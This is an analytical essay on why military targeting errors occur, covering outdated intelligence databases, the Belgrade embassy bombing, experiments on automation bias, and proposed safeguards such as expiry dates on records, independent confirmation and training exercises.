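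An illustrative case shows where improvement would have the most effect. Suppose 20 sites on a target list have become civilian, and new images exist of all of them:

| System | Changes recognised | Findings that reach the database | Records corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 25% | 4 of 20 |
| Perfect recognition | 100% | 25% | 5 of 20 |
| Better links between databases | 80% | 95% | 15 of 20 |

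Perfect recognition corrects one more record, while better links correct 11 more. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. A faster targeting system connected to the official database can deliver outdated records to commanders sooner.

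### The embassy in Belgrade

American targeting staff made a very similar mistake in 1999, long before Maven. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building as a target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that summer that three things had gone wrong. Officers had used a flawed method to locate the target agency from its street address. None of the military and intelligence databases used to check targets contained the embassy's correct location, although it had moved there several years earlier. And no later step in the review caught either mistake. The New York Times reported that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. It also quoted Tenet as saying that database maintenance had suffered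 because the workforce "has been spread thin".

The Belgrade reviewers could check the target against several databases, but these shared the same omission, so each additional check increased confidence without adding information. At Minab, the American military had the correct information, but the people choosing targets did not look where it was kept. More reviewers with the same records would probably not have prevented either strike.

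An intelligence officer had doubts about the Belgrade target and tried to raise them before the bombing, but the warning did not stop the mission. Correct warnings also failed to prevent some surprise attacks. A human check requires both someone who notices a problem and a procedure that halts the strike while others investigate.

### Experiments on automation bias

Investigators study the strikes that went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often people accept a machine's mistakes. Researchers can measure this in experiments, where they decide in advance when the machine will be wrong.

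In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were always accurate. Half the students also had an automated aid that usually told them when something needed attention. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them.

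Professionals make such errors too. Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested commercial pilots in a simulator and gave them a false engine-fire warning while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. In interviews, the pilots had said they would want other evidence before concluding an engine was on fire.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied 27 radiologists, whose work resembles that of an image analyst. The radiologists rated mammograms with advice that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the advice themselves, and made it wrong for 12 of 40 images after a first set in which it was always right. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

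| Radiologists | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the advice was right, so a force that judged its analysts only on such cases would not discover which of them could catch a mistake. When the advice was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. That group had only five people, though, and some of the images may have been hard to rate even without bad advice.

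In one of two studies that used military tasks, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match weapons to targets in a simulation, helped by software that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Some versions displayed information, and others recommended a decision. Correct help of either kind made people faster. When the software was right 80% of the time, wrong recommendations reduced people's accuracy more than wrong information did. The researchers advised designers who cannot guarantee correct recommendations to let users inspect the raw data. For Maven, that would mean showing the age and source of a building's label beside any recommendation to attack it.

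In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI could therefore make some operators worse at checking it. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently.

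None of these experiments put participants under fire or asked them to approve 1,000 targets in a day. Real consequences might make people more careful, while fatigue and time pressure would probably make them less so. The studies support the modest conclusion that a person's approval is not an independent check if the person mostly sees what the machine has selected. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 made a similar point (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

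### People also err without these tools

Defenders of systems like Maven can argue that errors would still happen without them. The CIA and the air force bombed an embassy by mistake without using AI. In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians after people watched the target and misjudged it.

Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the Minab strike. The school appeared in public business listings, and software can search far more sources than a team of analysts. This is plausible, but Central Command had a language model available and the strike still went ahead. Such a tool can help only if somebody uses it to check the target and the result is used to update the target list.

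Whether an aid improves decisions overall depends on how often it is right. Suppose an analyst working alone is right 70% of the time, and with an aid behaves like the inexperienced radiologists, who were right 80% of the time after good advice and 20% after bad. If the aid is right in a share r of cases, the analyst does better with it when:

0.8 × r + 0.2 × (1 − r) > 0.7

This is true when r is above about 83%. An aid that is right 95% of the time would raise the analyst's score to 77%, even though the analyst catches few of its mistakes. Automation bias alone is not a good reason to reject such an aid. But if an enemy's disguises reduce the aid's accuracy to 60%, the analyst scores 56%, much worse than without it.

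A system that lowers the error rate per target can still lead to more errors in total if it allows many more strikes. A staff that approves 100 targets a day and makes two serious errors in every 1,000 will average one error every five days. If a new system halves the error rate but lets the same staff approve 1,000 targets a day, they will average one error every day. The additional strikes might still save more lives than the extra errors take if they shorten the war, but a lower error rate per target does not show whether they will.

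### Expiry dates on intelligence

An expiry date would make a record unusable after a set period unless somebody confirmed it. At Minab, a two-year limit would have required several new checks between the building's separation from the base and the strike. The work is manageable for fixed sites. A command with 10,000 of them would have to recheck 5,000 a year. At two hours each, that would take 10,000 hours a year, which is the work of about six full-time analysts.

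The reported warnings in the targeting platform were a weak form of expiry date, and officials could bypass them. A stricter version would block the strike until somebody entered new evidence, unless a named senior officer signed an exception. A rule that required only another signature could have left the mistake in place, because staff had looked at the Minab site repeatedly without updating its label.

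### Independent confirmation

Confirmation helps most when it comes from a source that could not share the original error. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated labels, and each of three reviewers misses 10% of these. If the reviewers use different sources and make their errors independently, the chance that all three miss a given outdated label is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and an average of 0.02 outdated labels get through. If they all read the same database and make the same errors, two get through, although the procedure looks just as thorough.

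In *Pentagon Report* (2026), Bryant told The Intercept that staff should treat an agency's image and label as a starting point, confirm them with other intelligence, and study the target and nearby civilians as close to real time as possible. An automatic comparison with public maps could flag any listed target that a map shows as a school or clinic. But an enemy might respond by registering a missile depot as a kindergarten, so staff should investigate a flagged target rather than assume the map is right.

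A second person may not catch more errors. In a similar cockpit task, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid had failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Both members of each pair were looking at the same display. A better check would be to have a reviewer identify the building from recent images before seeing its official label.

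### Time for review

More time would have helped the Patriot crew, but crews can't take longer to decide when a missile is incoming. For such weapons, engineers have to build in extra time beforehand by detecting objects further away, sharing data from other radars and keeping launchers out of automatic mode unless a heavy attack is likely. All of these measures have drawbacks, and the last makes it more likely that a real missile gets through.

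The United States chose when its campaign would begin, and a school cannot move. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally check such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Commanders could have finished checking the target list before the war or left unverified sites off it. They had military reasons to strike early, because ships and crews disperse once a war begins, but this applies less to a building whose use nobody has recently confirmed.

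Human checks need skilled reviewers as well as time. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. If a command saves hours with Maven and then cuts its reviewers, the saved time goes into listing more targets instead of checking them.

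### Training on known failures

In the experiment with pairs, Skitka and colleagues also warned some participants about automation bias. Those participants followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unreported events as the others. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Students who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail. The researchers still did not expect such training to eliminate the problem.

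Exercises with deliberately wrong records could test whether a targeting staff catches errors. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. An exercise could include 50 outdated labels among 1,000 targets, have staff review the targets at a wartime pace, and count how many of the outdated labels they catch. Even if they caught all 50, their true miss rate could be as high as 6% by the rule of three. If staff did poorly, commanders would know before a war that they need more reviewers or a shorter list.

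Staff who know that an exercise contains wrong records may check more carefully than usual. The records would also need to contain several kinds of error, because a reviewer who has practised only on misidentified vehicles may not think to question a correct picture of a building with the wrong name attached.
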